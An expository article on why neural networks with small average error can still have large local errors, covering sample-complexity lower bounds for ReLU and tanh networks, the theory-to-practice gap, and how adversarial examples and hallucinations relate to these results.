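# Adversarial examples and hallucinations as local failures of accurate neural networks

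## What is the difference between accuracy on average and accuracy on every input?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs roughly match a set of examples, and developers then judge the network by its average error on further examples of the same kind. That average can be tiny even if the network is badly wrong on a few inputs. Two well-known failures look like cases of this. An adversarial example is an input on which the network fails after someone has changed it slightly, in a way that should not alter the answer. A hallucination is plausible content in a model's output that the input or the facts do not support. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, suggested that large local errors explain both. Because "error"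 has several meanings in this literature, testing their suggestion requires specifying which one is meant.

### Four measures of error

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the image classification dataset CIFAR-10 as its running example. The dataset contains 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each picture is a list of colour values, so a classifier is a function from lists of numbers to labels. The examples specify what the function should return for those 60,000 lists, but not for any others.

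In general, an unknown correct function $u$ takes an input $x$ (a list of $d$ numbers, say between 0 and 1) and returns a number $u(x)$. A point sample is one input together with its correct output. Training on $m$ point samples produces a network $f$. Since $u$ could take any values between the samples, every guarantee about $f$ requires assuming that $u$ belongs to some known set of functions, called the target class.

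The pointwise error is the gap at one input:

$$e(x) = |f(x) - u(x)|.$$

The average error is the mean of that gap over inputs drawn from a stated distribution $P$:

$$\|e\|_1 = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[e(x)].$$

The L^p errors are a family that contains the average as its first member. One raises the pointwise error to the power $p$, averages, and takes the $p$-th root:

$$\|e\|_p = \left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[e(x)^p]\right)^{1/p}.$$

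A larger $p$ gives large local errors more weight. Most statistical theory uses $p = 2$, the root of the mean squared error. At the far end of the family stands the uniform error, also known as the sup-norm or L-infinity error, which is the largest pointwise error anywhere in the domain:

$$\|e\|_\infty = \sup_x e(x).$$

(Berner and colleagues use the essential supremum, which ignores sets of inputs with zero volume. For continuous functions on a cube this makes no difference.)

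Unlike the average error, the uniform error does not depend on $P$. If the uniform error is below 0.01, the average error is below 0.01 under every distribution on the same domain, including those not considered during training. Berner and colleagues therefore count any use in which the data change after training among those that need uniform accuracy, along with face authentication and the numerical solution of differential equations.

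When the output is a label, the pointwise error is either 0 or 1. Its average is the probability of a wrong label, which learning theorists call the true risk. The uniform error is not very useful here, because a single wrong input makes it 1. So theorists usually study the numerical score that a classifier computes before it picks a label. For example, a network might pick the label "cat" when the score is above zero. If its score has uniform error below 0.1, it gives the right label at every input where the correct score is at least 0.1 away from zero.

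### What a small average error bounds

A small average does limit something, namely the size of the region where the error is large. Let $t$ be any threshold. The inputs with an error of at least $t$ contribute at least $t$ times their total probability to the average, and the remaining inputs cannot contribute less than nothing. Hence Markov's inequality:

$$P\big(e(x) \ge t\big) \le \frac{\|e\|_1}{t}.$$

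With an average error of 0.001, at most 1% of inputs can have an error of 0.1 or more. But the inequality doesn't limit how large the error can be on those inputs. If the bad region is a hundred times smaller, the error there can be a hundred times larger at the same average. The same argument for the other L^p errors shows that the fraction of inputs with error at least $t$ is at most $(\|e\|_p/t)^p$. This bound tightens quickly as $p$ grows, but for any finite $p$ it still allows arbitrarily large errors on a small enough region.

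In high dimension, the gap between average and worst-case error can be larger than intuition suggests. Take inputs with ten coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and a network that is exactly right except on one cube of side 0.1, where its error is 1. The cube covers a tenth of the range of every coordinate, but its volume is only $0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$, so the average error for uniformly distributed inputs is $10^{-10}$. The $L^2$ error is $10^{-5}$, the $L^{10}$ error is 0.1, and the uniform error is 1.

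Would testing find the cube? A million uniformly random test points hit it with probability

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-10})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{-4},$$

about 1 in 10,000. In the other 9,999 cases the test reports a perfect score. For an even chance of a single hit one needs about 6.9 billion points. A clean run of a million tests does support a conclusion (with 95% confidence, the bad region has probability below roughly 3 in a million), but that is again a statement about the region's size, and the cube is some 30,000 times smaller than the limit.

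An error that is zero outside a small region and possibly large inside it is a bump function, and whether a fitted function can hide one depends on how sharply it can bend. A linear function cannot. If it is off by a lot at one point, it is off over a wide area, and Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, show that for linear regression the uniform error is at most a fixed multiple of the L^2 error. For curved functions they use a classical result, the Gagliardo–Nirenberg inequality. Applied to the difference $g = f - u$ on a $d$-dimensional unit cube with uniformly distributed inputs, it reads, up to a constant factor,

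$$\|g\|_\infty \lesssim \|g\|_{C^\alpha}^{\,d/(2\alpha+d)} \cdot \|g\|_{2}^{\,2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the order of smoothness, and the first factor on the right is large when $g$ or its derivatives up to that order are large. For very smooth functions ($\alpha$ much larger than $d$), the exponent on the L^2 error is close to 1, so the two errors shrink at nearly the same rate. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are made of linear pieces with kinks between them, so the argument works only for $\alpha$ up to 1. With $\alpha = 1$ in ten dimensions, the exponent is about 1/6. Cutting the L^2 error by a factor of a million, at the same steepness, then lowers the upper bound on the uniform error by a factor of ten.

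Berner and colleagues give an example with a trained network in one dimension, where the gap between average and uniform error should be mildest. The function to learn was $\log(\sin(50x) + 2) + \sin(5x)$, a fast ripple on top of a slow wave. They trained a ReLU network with 22 layers of width 50 on 1,000 uniformly distributed samples for 5,000 passes through the data, and estimated the errors at $2^{24}$ random points, nearly 17 million. The average error was 0.0028. The uniform error was 0.19, about 68 times as large, for a function whose values span roughly 3. By Markov's inequality, an error of 0.1 or more can occur on at most 2.8% of the interval, so a plot of the whole curve looks nearly perfect and the misfit is visible only when zoomed in. Each period of the fast ripple contained about 126 samples on average, so a shortage of data is not an obvious explanation.

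The target function comes from *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation* (Adcock and Dexter, 2020), which compared trained networks with the guarantees of approximation theory. It found that training performed relatively poorly even on functions for which a good network provably exists. The figure in Berner and colleagues shows a single run chosen as an illustration, so it is little evidence of how common such gaps are.

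### Where the link to adversarial examples and hallucinations comes from

Berner and colleagues link the two failures in one sentence of the same paper's introduction. They write that good average performance with large errors in some regions is "at the heart of several observed instabilities", and they list adversarial examples and hallucinations in tomographic images and machine translation, citing other people's work for each. They neither prove nor test the link. Their theorems concern how many samples any algorithm needs for a given uniform accuracy, and their experiments fit small networks to synthetic functions. The closing discussion is more modest. They hope that further work on sample requirements will help explain phenomena "such as adversarial examples", and they don't mention hallucinations there.

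Part of the link between adversarial examples and pointwise error follows from the definition of an adversarial example. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines the term for two classes, using a classifier $h$ and the true classification $g$. An input $x'$ is an adversarial example to $x$ with perturbation $\delta$ if the two inputs are at most $\delta$ apart, $g$ puts them in the same class, and $h$ is right on $x$ but wrong on $x'$. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a cat "cat", then label it "truck" after a change in the pixel values too faint for a person to notice. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which Berner and colleagues cite, describes how small additions to the input produce large changes in the output of the network's last layer. If the correct output hardly changes between $x$ and $x'$ but the network's output changes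 a lot, the pointwise error must be large at one of the two inputs.

So every adversarial example is an input with a large pointwise error that lies close to an input with a small one. The definition doesn't specify how much of the input space such examples fill, so the idea that they occupy a tiny hidden region would need separate support. A large error also doesn't always produce an adversarial example. As the same textbook points out, a classifier can be wrong on part of its data and have no adversarial examples, because the wrong inputs may all lie further than $\delta$ from the inputs it gets right.

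Hallucination is harder to define. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word for plausible falsehoods. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the authors, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 after they submitted research containing court cases that a language model had invented. Other hallucinations contradict the prompt itself. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, instead of 1.

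A birthday has one correct value, so a wrong date is a pointwise error. Because the model gave three different outputs for one input, the error at that input can be defined as the probability of a wrong answer. Most requests for text have no single correct output, so there is no function $u$ to subtract. Kalai and colleagues instead divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and study the probability that the model produces an error. This probability is an average over the model's outputs, not the largest error over inputs.

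The translation work behind the claim uses yet another definition. *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller, Rios and Sennrich, 2019) defines a hallucination as a translation that is fluent but unrelated to the source text, and studies it as a failure on kinds of text absent from training. A follow-up, *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), used a manual count and found hallucinations in 33–35% of translations from unfamiliar domains, against 1–2% in the familiar one. A third of a test set is a large share, but text of that kind may have little weight in the training distribution, in which case the average error was low because the average hardly covered it. That fits the contrast between average and uniform error, but it doesn't require a narrow bump between samples.

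### Uniform convergence and L-infinity attacks

Two standard terms invite a misreading here. In learning theory, "uniform convergence" usually has nothing to do with the largest error over inputs. Sterkenburg and colleagues state the textbook version. Let $L_S(h)$ be the share of training examples that a classifier $h$ gets wrong, and $L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)$ its true risk. A class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers has the property if, given enough training examples, it holds with high probability that

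$$|L_S(h) - L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } h \in \mathcal{H} \text{ at once}.$$

"Uniform" refers to the candidate models, and both quantities inside the bars are averages over inputs. The network with the bad cube could belong to such a class, because its measured error would be 0 and its true risk $10^{-10}$, which are nearly equal. Ding and colleagues instead use "uniform convergence" to mean that the uniform error over inputs shrinks as data accumulate. They prove that ReLU networks fitted by least squares can reach the best possible $L^2$ rate while their uniform error falls far more slowly.

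The two senses can get mixed up within one paper. Thompson (2025), in *How Much Data Is Enough?*, asks when models that match images with text are reliable enough for medicine, and explains "uniformly" as "controlling the maximum deviation between predicted and true outcomes across all inputs". However, the central lemma bounds the gap between measured and true averages, and takes the maximum over the model's parameters rather than over inputs. A classifier that satisfies it could misclassify every patient with a condition that affects 1 person in 10,000, because this would add only 0.0001 to the average error. One could also control the error rate of each patient group, as Thompson allows, but this would still not guarantee accuracy for each patient within a group.

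The other term is "L-infinity attack". Here the L-infinity norm measures the change to the input, as the largest change in any single coordinate. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 numbers in all. If they are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.01 lets an attacker shift every one of them by up to 0.01 at the same time. The budget limits what the attacker may do and sets no limit on how wrong the network becomes. Both uses of the norm fit into one formula for the worst error within reach of an attack on $x$:

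$$\sup_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \delta} e(x').$$

The norm under the "sup" defines a small box around one input, and the "sup" takes the largest pointwise error inside that box. With a Euclidean budget, the box becomes a ball. The budget is part of what security researchers call a threat model, which states the changes an attacker may make. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that a robustness guarantee may depend on a threat model that natural changes in the data need not satisfy, so a network that is safe inside every such box could still fail on the unfamiliar texts that the translation systems handled badly.

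## How many samples does accuracy on every input require?

A million random test points would almost certainly miss the bad cube of side 0.1 from the earlier example, and training samples can miss such a region in the same way. The number of samples needed to rule this out depends on the class of functions being learned. Berner and colleagues proved that this number grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates when the correct function is itself a ReLU network of known size, as when someone tries to copy a deployed model by querying it. The result holds for every algorithm, however long it runs, because fewer samples contain too little information to determine the function accurately on every input.

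### A lower bound for ReLU networks

The target class contains every function on the $d$-dimensional unit cube that a ReLU network with $L$ layers, at most $3d$ units per layer and bounded coefficients can compute. In each layer, the matrix of weights and the list of constants called biases must each have an $\ell^q$ norm, $(\sum |w|^q)^{1/q}$, of at most $c$. For $q = \infty$, no single coefficient can exceed $c$ in absolute value, and for $q = 2$, the square root of the sum of squared coefficients can't exceed $c$.

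Suppose an algorithm reconstructs every function in this class to uniform error $\varepsilon$ from $m$ point samples. Then

$$m \ge \left(\frac{\Omega}{32d}\right)^d \varepsilon^{-d}, \qquad \Omega = \begin{cases} \dfrac{c^L\, d^{\,1-2/q}}{8 \cdot 3^{2/q}} & \text{if } q \le 2,\\[2ex] \dfrac{c^L\,(3d)^{(L-1)(1-2/q)}}{48} & \text{if } q \ge 2. \end{cases}$$

Because of the factor $\varepsilon^{-d}$, halving the tolerated error multiplies the bound by $2^d$, which is 8 in three dimensions and 32,768 in fifteen. The quantity $\Omega$ reflects how steep the functions in the class can be. It grows with the depth $L$ because each layer can amplify the output of the layer before it.

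For $q = \infty$ and $\varepsilon = 1/1024$ the formula simplifies to

$$m \ge 2^d \cdot c^{dL} \cdot (3d)^{d(L-2)} = \left(2\,c^L (3d)^{L-2}\right)^d.$$

For a very small network with $d = 3$ inputs, three layers, width up to 9 and coefficients up to 2, the expression in brackets is $2 \cdot 8 \cdot 9 = 144$. The algorithm therefore needs at least $144^3 = 2{,}985{,}984$ samples, although the network has only 136 coefficients. For $d = 15$, $L = 7$ and $c = 2$, Berner and colleagues note that the required number of samples exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The formula gives about $10^{160}$ samples, and the usual estimate for atoms is around $10^{80}$.

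These figures depend heavily on the cap. If $c = 2$ instead caps the root of the sum of squares ($q = 2$), the bound for the small network drops from 3 million samples to 45, and the bound for the large one drops to about $7 \times 10^{15}$. The exponential growth in $d$ remains, but Berner and colleagues point out that under strong regularisation it becomes visible only for very small $\varepsilon$.

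### Why some bump escapes every sample

The proof uses bump functions that a small network can compute exactly. Write $\rho(t) = \max(0, t)$ for the ReLU function, and pick a centre $y$ and a sharpness $M$. Along one coordinate, two ReLU units produce a tent:

$$\tfrac12\,\rho\!\left(x_j - y_j + \tfrac1M\right) - \rho(x_j - y_j) = \frac{1}{2M}\,T_j(x_j),$$

where $T_j$ is zero up to $y_j - 1/M$, climbs to 1 at $y_j$ and then falls at the same rate. To the right of the tent it goes on falling below zero. That does no harm, because the next layer adds the $d$ tents, subtracts $d - 1$ and replaces negative results with zero:

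$$\vartheta(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{j=1}^{d} T_j(x_j) - (d-1)\Big).$$

No tent exceeds 1, so the sum can exceed $d - 1$ only where every tent is positive. The function $\vartheta$ therefore equals 1 at $y$ and vanishes outside a cube of side $2/M$ around it. The remaining layers multiply the bump by as much as the cap on the coefficients allows. For $q = \infty$ and width $3d$, the construction reaches the height

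$$h = \frac{c^L\,(3d)^{L-2}}{2M}.$$

A narrower bump is thus also a lower one, since the cap limits the steepness.

In the three-dimensional example, the bump's height is $36/M$. With $M = 36{,}000$ it is 0.001, just above the tolerance of $1/1024$. The unit cube can be divided into $18{,}000^3$ cells of side $2/M = 1/18{,}000$, about 5.8 trillion in total, each with room for one such bump. An algorithm with fewer samples than cells leaves at least one cell without a sample in its interior. If the correct function is the bump in that cell, every sample is zero, as it would be for the zero function or the same bump turned upside down. The algorithm must therefore give the same output in all three cases, and that output must differ by at least 0.001 from either the bump or the upside-down bump.

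For an algorithm without randomness, this direct count gives 5.8 trillion samples, far more than the theorem's 3 million. The theorem's constants are looser because it must also cover algorithms that make random choices.

Choosing each sample point based on earlier answers doesn't help. As long as every answer is zero, a deterministic algorithm samples a fixed sequence of points, and the bump can lie away from all of them. A randomised algorithm might find any particular bump by luck, so the proof averages over a grid of bumps. If an algorithm uses $m$ samples on average, then by Markov's inequality at least half of its runs use no more than $2m$. The grid has at least $4m$ separate cells, each with a bump of height $h$ that may point up or down. A run with at most $2m$ samples reaches at most half of the cells. In each cell it doesn't sample, its output is the same for both signs of the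 bump, so its error averaged over the two signs is at least $h$. Its error averaged over all cells is therefore at least $h/2$. Even if the longer runs made no error, the average over all runs would be at least $h/4$, so at least one bump must have an expected error that large.

Sampling derivatives would not help either. A bump has zero slope as well as zero height outside its cell, so the argument also applies to physics-informed networks, which are trained on the derivatives in a differential equation.

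A tolerance of $1/1024$ is extremely strict in the fifteen-dimensional example, where a network with every coefficient at 2 can output values up to about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$, but the argument also works for functions that stay between 0 and 1. With $M \approx 1.2 \times 10^{10}$, the bump has height 1 and the cube holds more than $10^{146}$ cells. With fewer samples than cells, a deterministic algorithm has an error of at least 1/2 on either the zero function or some bump. A more serious objection is that this bump climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of less than $10^{-10}$, and few quantities that people want to predict change that steeply.

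### How many samples are enough

The upper bound shows how much a limit on steepness helps. A function has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ if its outputs at any two inputs differ by at most $\Lambda$ times the distance between those inputs. ReLU never increases distances, so the Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of the largest stretching factors of its weight matrices. For the small three-dimensional network, that product is at most $8 \cdot \sqrt3 \cdot 81 \approx 1{,}122$.

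The algorithm behind the upper bound is very simple. Cut the cube into $K^d$ equal cells, sample the function at the centre of each, and use that value throughout the cell. No point lies further than $\sqrt d/(2K)$ from its centre, so the uniform error is at most

$$\Lambda \cdot \frac{\sqrt d}{2K}.$$

For the small network this is $972/K$. Reducing it to $1/1024$ takes $K = 995{,}328$, or about $10^{18}$ samples. The true requirement for a deterministic algorithm is thus between 5.8 trillion and a million trillion samples. Berner and colleagues show that their two bounds scale the same way with $m$, $c$ and $L$ but differ in a factor that depends on $d$ and $q$. They conjecture that neither bound is quite optimal.

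Functions that change slowly need far fewer samples, but the number is still exponential in $d$. Suppose the output never changes by more than the largest change in any coordinate, and the tolerated error is 0.1. A pyramid of height 0.1 then fits in a cell of side 0.2, and the cube holds $5^d$ such cells. That is 125 cells in three dimensions, about 30 billion in fifteen, and about $10^{2147}$ for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture. A guarantee for natural pictures alone could require fewer samples, since they fill only a small part of the cube.

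For the $L^2$ error, a number of samples polynomial in $d$ is enough. A short counting argument gives the reason. Suppose the correct function has values between 0 and 1. Round every coefficient of the network finely, which leaves a finite number $N$ of candidate functions, and cut off their outputs at 0 and 1. Call a candidate bad if its $L^2$ error exceeds $\varepsilon$. Its squared error never exceeds 1, so it must be wrong by at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt2$ on a region of probability at least $\varepsilon^2/2$. A random sample lands in that region, and exposes the candidate, with at least that probability. The chance that any bad candidate survives $m$ samples is at most

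$$N\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)^m \le N e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2},$$

which is tiny once $m$ is somewhat larger than $(2/\varepsilon^2)\ln N$. The logarithm makes the difference. Doubling the number of coefficients squares $N$ but only doubles $\ln N$.

The fifteen-dimensional network has 11,116 coefficients. With $10^{20}$ possible values for each, $\ln N$ is about 512,000, and about 10 billion random samples guarantee an $L^2$ error of 0.01 with high probability. Guaranteeing a uniform error below 1/2 on the same functions takes more than $10^{146}$ samples. A narrow bump can cause a large uniform error but adds little to the $L^2$ error, so the samples don't need to rule out candidates that differ from the truth only by such a bump. This bound doesn't cover computing time. Searching through all the candidates would take far too long, and Berner and colleagues note that even standard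 methods of finding the best fit may be computationally infeasible.

### From a small average error to a small largest error

A Lipschitz bound also allows one to convert an average error into a uniform one. Let $g = f - u$ be the difference between the network and the correct function. Suppose $g$ changes by at most $\Lambda r$ when no coordinate changes by more than $r$. If the largest error is $E$, then $|g|$ is still at least $E/2$ at every input whose coordinates all lie within $E/(2\Lambda)$ of the worst point. Even if the worst point is a corner of the domain, this region contains a cube of side $E/(2\Lambda)$, provided that this is at most 1. The average error must therefore be at least

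$$\|g\|_1 \ge \frac{E}{2}\left(\frac{E}{2\Lambda}\right)^d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E \le 2\left(\Lambda^d\, \|g\|_1\right)^{1/(d+1)}.$$

The exponent $1/(d+1)$ is what makes the conversion weak in high dimension. With $\Lambda = 1$, the inequality gives the following figures.

| Input coordinates | Bound on the largest error if the average is one in a million | Average error that guarantees a largest error of 0.01 |
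|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | 0.02 | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 10 | 0.57 | $5 \times 10^{-26}$ |
| 100 | 1.7 | $4 \times 10^{-233}$ |

In 100 dimensions the bound is useless, because a function with $\Lambda = 1$ already varies by at most 1 over the whole cube. A better derivation would not tighten the bound much. In ten dimensions, for example, an error shaped like a pyramid in one corner of the cube can average one in a million and still reach 0.35 at its peak without exceeding the limit on steepness.

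The same reasoning for the $L^2$ error gives $E \le 2\Lambda^{d/(d+2)}\|g\|_2^{2/(d+2)}$, with the same exponents as the Gagliardo–Nirenberg inequality for $\alpha = 1$. If the $L^2$ error falls like $n^{-1/2}$ with $n$ training examples, the uniform error is only guaranteed to fall like $n^{-1/(d+2)}$. Ding and colleagues show that the uniform error of least-squares fits with ReLU networks can fall similarly slowly. They assume smooth target functions, uniformly distributed inputs, bounded noise and fitted networks with bounded steepness. For networks in a certain range of widths and depths, the worst-case uniform error falls no faster than $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, however smooth the target is. In ten dimensions with smoothness of order ten, the best $L^2$ rate is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the $L^2$ error takes 8 times as much data, while halving the uniform error takes about 2,000 times as much.

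The obstacle here differs from the one in the theorem of Berner and colleagues, because a smooth target has no narrow bumps that the samples could miss. Ding and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the kinks in the fitted ReLU network. They prove that networks with smooth activations can do much better when the target is built from functions of a few variables each.

### The theory-to-practice gap

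In classical approximation theory, proving that an accurate approximation exists has often led to a method for finding one. For neural networks, this step can fail. Adcock and Dexter observed the failure in experiments and called it the theory-to-practice gap. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) proved that the gap exists.

They compare two rates. A function has approximation rate $\alpha$ if, for every $n$, some network with at most $n$ nonzero coefficients matches it to within $n^{-\alpha}$ everywhere. The sampling rate is $\beta$ if an algorithm that sees only $m$ point samples of any such function can guarantee an error of at most a constant times $m^{-\beta}$. If about $n$ samples were enough to determine the $n$ unknown coefficients, $\beta$ would equal $\alpha$.

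For polynomials that hope is justified. A polynomial of degree $n$ in $d$ variables has roughly $n^d$ coefficients, and about as many samples are enough to exploit its accuracy. For networks with bounded coefficients and at most $\ell \ge 3$ layers, Grohs and Voigtlaender found that the best possible rate for the uniform error is exactly

$$\beta = \frac1d \cdot \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \lfloor \ell/2 \rfloor},$$

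where the brackets mean rounding down. However large $\alpha$ is, $\beta$ never exceeds $1/d$. Take ten inputs, three layers and $\alpha = 4$. A network needs 1.8 times as many coefficients to represent the function ten times more accurately. Since $\beta = 0.08$, an algorithm needs about 3 trillion times as many samples to find an approximation that is ten times better. If the depth may grow without limit, the best rate is zero, because deep networks can make very steep bumps out of few coefficients.

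Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, extended the result to all $L^p$ errors with a shorter proof. Whatever $N$ sample points an algorithm uses, a randomly chosen location has at least an even chance of being further than $\tfrac14 N^{-1/d}$ from all of them in some coordinate. One bump with a random sign at that location then does the work of the whole grid. The result is

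$$\beta \le \frac1p + \frac1d \cdot \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \lfloor \ell/2 \rfloor} \le \frac1p + \frac1d.$$

The $1/p$ term comes from the volume of the empty region, which is about $1/N$, so an error of fixed height on it has an $L^p$ size of about $N^{-1/p}$. The $1/d$ term appears because the bump must get lower as the region gets narrower. For the uniform error, $1/p$ is zero and only the $1/d$ term remains. For the $L^2$ error in ten dimensions, the bound caps the rate at 0.6, where the 2021 result allowed up to 1.5. In high dimension, no algorithm can make the $L^2$ error shrink much faster than $m^{-1/2}$, the rate at which the average of $m$ random draws converges. Whether the $1/d$ term is needed for finite $p$ is an open problem.

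Convergence rates are worst for operator learning, where the input is a whole function. For example, a network might receive the initial temperature along a rod and predict the temperature at some later time. Such an input has infinitely many coordinates, so $d$ can grow without limit in the bound. Grohs and colleagues show that the best $L^p$ rate is then at most $1/p$, and that no positive rate exists for the uniform error, even if networks can approximate the operator arbitrarily fast. They prove this for two common designs, deep operator networks and neural operators based on integral kernels. The uniform error can still shrink, but more slowly than any power of $N$. If it fell like $1/\ln N$, for instance, cutting it to a tenth would require increasing the number of samples from a thousand to $10^{30}$.

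### Other activations and typical functions

The constructions above work because a ReLU network can be exactly zero outside a small region. *Sampling Complexity of Deep Approximation Spaces* (2023) took a first step beyond ReLU by studying networks whose activation squares the positive part of its input. At fixed depth, the best uniform rate for functions that such networks approximate arbitrarily fast is between $1/d$ and $8/d$, so the rate still depends on the dimension $d$.

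Tanh networks are harder to analyze, because a tanh network that is zero on a whole region is zero everywhere. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision*, avoid this problem by assuming that the computer rounds very small numbers to zero. Applying a tanh layer repeatedly can push values towards one of two fixed points, which turns a gentle slope into a sharp step. They combine these steps into bumps whose tails fall below the rounding threshold. In their example, with 15 inputs, 12 layers, width 45 and coefficients up to 2, even $10^{71}$ samples leave a uniform error of at least 0.49.

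The threshold in that example is $10^{-69}$, and ordinary double-precision arithmetic can represent much smaller numbers near zero. Regardless of the hardware, for any algorithm with that many samples there are two networks whose sampled values differ by at most $2 \times 10^{-69}$ while the networks themselves differ by about 0.5 somewhere. Any method that told them apart would have to amplify measurement errors by a factor of more than $10^{68}$. So smooth activations alone don't remove the barrier. The better rates of Ding and colleagues also need a target with a simple structure, whereas Grohs and Trödler allow every tanh network of the given size.

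All these lower bounds are worst-case results. Every algorithm does badly on at least one function in the target class, but Berner and colleagues leave open whether this is typical. The bump networks have carefully aligned weights, and the theorem doesn't establish how often similar networks occur in practice, though Berner and colleagues' experiments with randomly generated networks have some bearing on this. In the proof, the correct function has the bump, and the algorithm's mistake is to leave it out. The proof doesn't show that a trained network must add a bump where the correct function is flat.

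### Target classes without hidden bumps

Prior knowledge about the target can remove the barrier. A polynomial in one variable of degree less than $m$ is determined by its values at $m$ different points, because the difference between two such polynomials has at most $m - 1$ zeros unless it is zero everywhere. So no such polynomial can vanish at all the samples and be large between them. The choice of points still matters when the values contain small errors. Grohs and Trödler recall that highly accurate reconstruction of analytic functions from equally spaced points is necessarily unstable, while Chebyshev points, which are denser near the ends of the interval, allow both accuracy and stability.

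Berner and colleagues list two further classes of functions for which the number of samples stays manageable. The first is polynomials in many variables with only a few nonzero terms, which compressed sensing can recover from few measurements. The second is certain reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, in which a function's norm limits its value at every point. For operators, Grohs and colleagues point to holomorphic ones, which extend the idea of functions with convergent power series to infinite dimensions. Earlier work established positive rates for these operators. Grohs and colleagues leave open whether it would help to have data that contain information about the function away from the sample point. In exact learning, for example, an algorithm can query for a counterexample to its current guess.

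Such knowledge can help even if the result must be a neural network. If the target is close to a polynomial, one can fit the polynomial first and then write it as a network. Berner and colleagues mention this approach, but add that it would be very different from deep learning as people practise it, since the polynomial would determine most of the network's coefficients in advance.

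## Do networks trained in practice hide large local errors?

The lower bound for ReLU networks guarantees that every algorithm fails on some target, but that target may be a function nobody would want to learn. Controlled experiments better show what ordinary training does. The researchers know the correct function everywhere, so they can measure the error between samples as well as at them. They find large local errors, though the causes differ.

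A narrow peak in the pointwise error can come from either the target or the network. If the target has a spike between the samples, the network misses it. The proof of the lower bound relies on this kind of missed spike. If the target is smooth but the network bends away from it between samples, the network has an added spike. The two need different remedies, because a missed spike means that the samples lacked the necessary information, whereas an added spike can appear even when the samples would have been enough for a better method.

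### Missed spikes in random teacher networks

Berner and colleagues trained "student" networks on samples from "teacher" networks, which had known weights and supplied the correct outputs. The teachers had five layers of width 32, with every coefficient drawn at random between −0.5 and 0.5. The students had the same depth and a width of 32, 512 or 2,048, so each could in principle represent its teacher exactly. The experiment comprised 8,640 training runs, one for each combination of two input dimensions (1 and 3), four sample sizes (100 to 100,000), 40 teachers, three student widths, three batch sizes and three random seeds.

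For each sample size, Berner and colleagues reported the error of the best combination of width and batch size on its hardest teacher, averaged over the seeds. The uniform error was clearly larger than the L^1 and L^2 errors in both dimensions. In one dimension, it also seemed to stop falling as the number of samples grew.

Berner and colleagues plotted one one-dimensional case with 100 samples. The L^1 error was 0.00024, the L^2 error was 0.00039, and the uniform error was 0.0027, about eleven times the L^1 error. Markov's inequality, applied to the L^2 error, implies that the error exceeds half its maximum on at most about 8% of the interval. They attribute the large errors to spikes of the teacher that no sample covers.

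These spikes are far milder than the ones in the proof. In one dimension, each of the teacher's four hidden layers multiplies the expected squared slope by $32 \cdot \tfrac{1}{12} \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac43$, because there are 32 units, the coefficients have variance 1/12 and a unit is active half the time. The output layer contributes another factor of 1/12. The root-mean-square slope is therefore

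$$\sqrt{\left(\tfrac43\right)^4 \cdot \tfrac1{12}} \approx 0.51.$$

With the same architecture and the same cap on the coefficients, the aligned weights from the proof give a spike with a slope of 5,120, about ten thousand times steeper than a random teacher network with a slope of 0.5. That random teacher changes by 0.005 over the average gap between 100 samples, so an error of 0.0027 does not require an unusually steep function. The experiment supports the mechanism in the proof, but not the idea that typical networks contain spikes as large as the proof allows.

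Missed spikes also can't easily explain why the uniform error stopped improving. Going from 100 to 100,000 samples shrinks the average gap between samples a thousandfold, so a given teacher can change much less within a gap. At the larger sample sizes, imperfect training is a more likely cause.

### Added spikes on smooth targets

For the ripple function from the beginning, by contrast, the samples contained enough information, and the network itself introduced the uniform error of 0.19. The function's second derivative never exceeds 2,525 in absolute value, so a straight line between two neighbouring samples at distance $g$ is wrong by at most $2{,}525\,g^2/8$. Among 1,000 random points on an interval of length 1, the largest gap is typically about 0.0075. Connecting neighbouring samples with straight lines would therefore typically have given an error of at most 0.018, about a tenth of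 the network's.

Adcock and Dexter saw added spikes more directly. They trained fully connected ReLU networks of many sizes on functions of one to eight variables, mostly with up to about 1,000 noiseless samples, and repeated each setting 20 times with new sample points. One network with 20 hidden layers of 200 units reached a mean squared training error of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ on a smooth target and still had a spike near $x = 0.2334$. With 1,000 samples, for example, that training error means the network can be off by at most $\sqrt{1000 \cdot 5 \times 10^{-7}} \approx 0.022$ at any sample, so a taller spike must lie between samples. A network with 800 units per layer had several such spikes throughout the interval.

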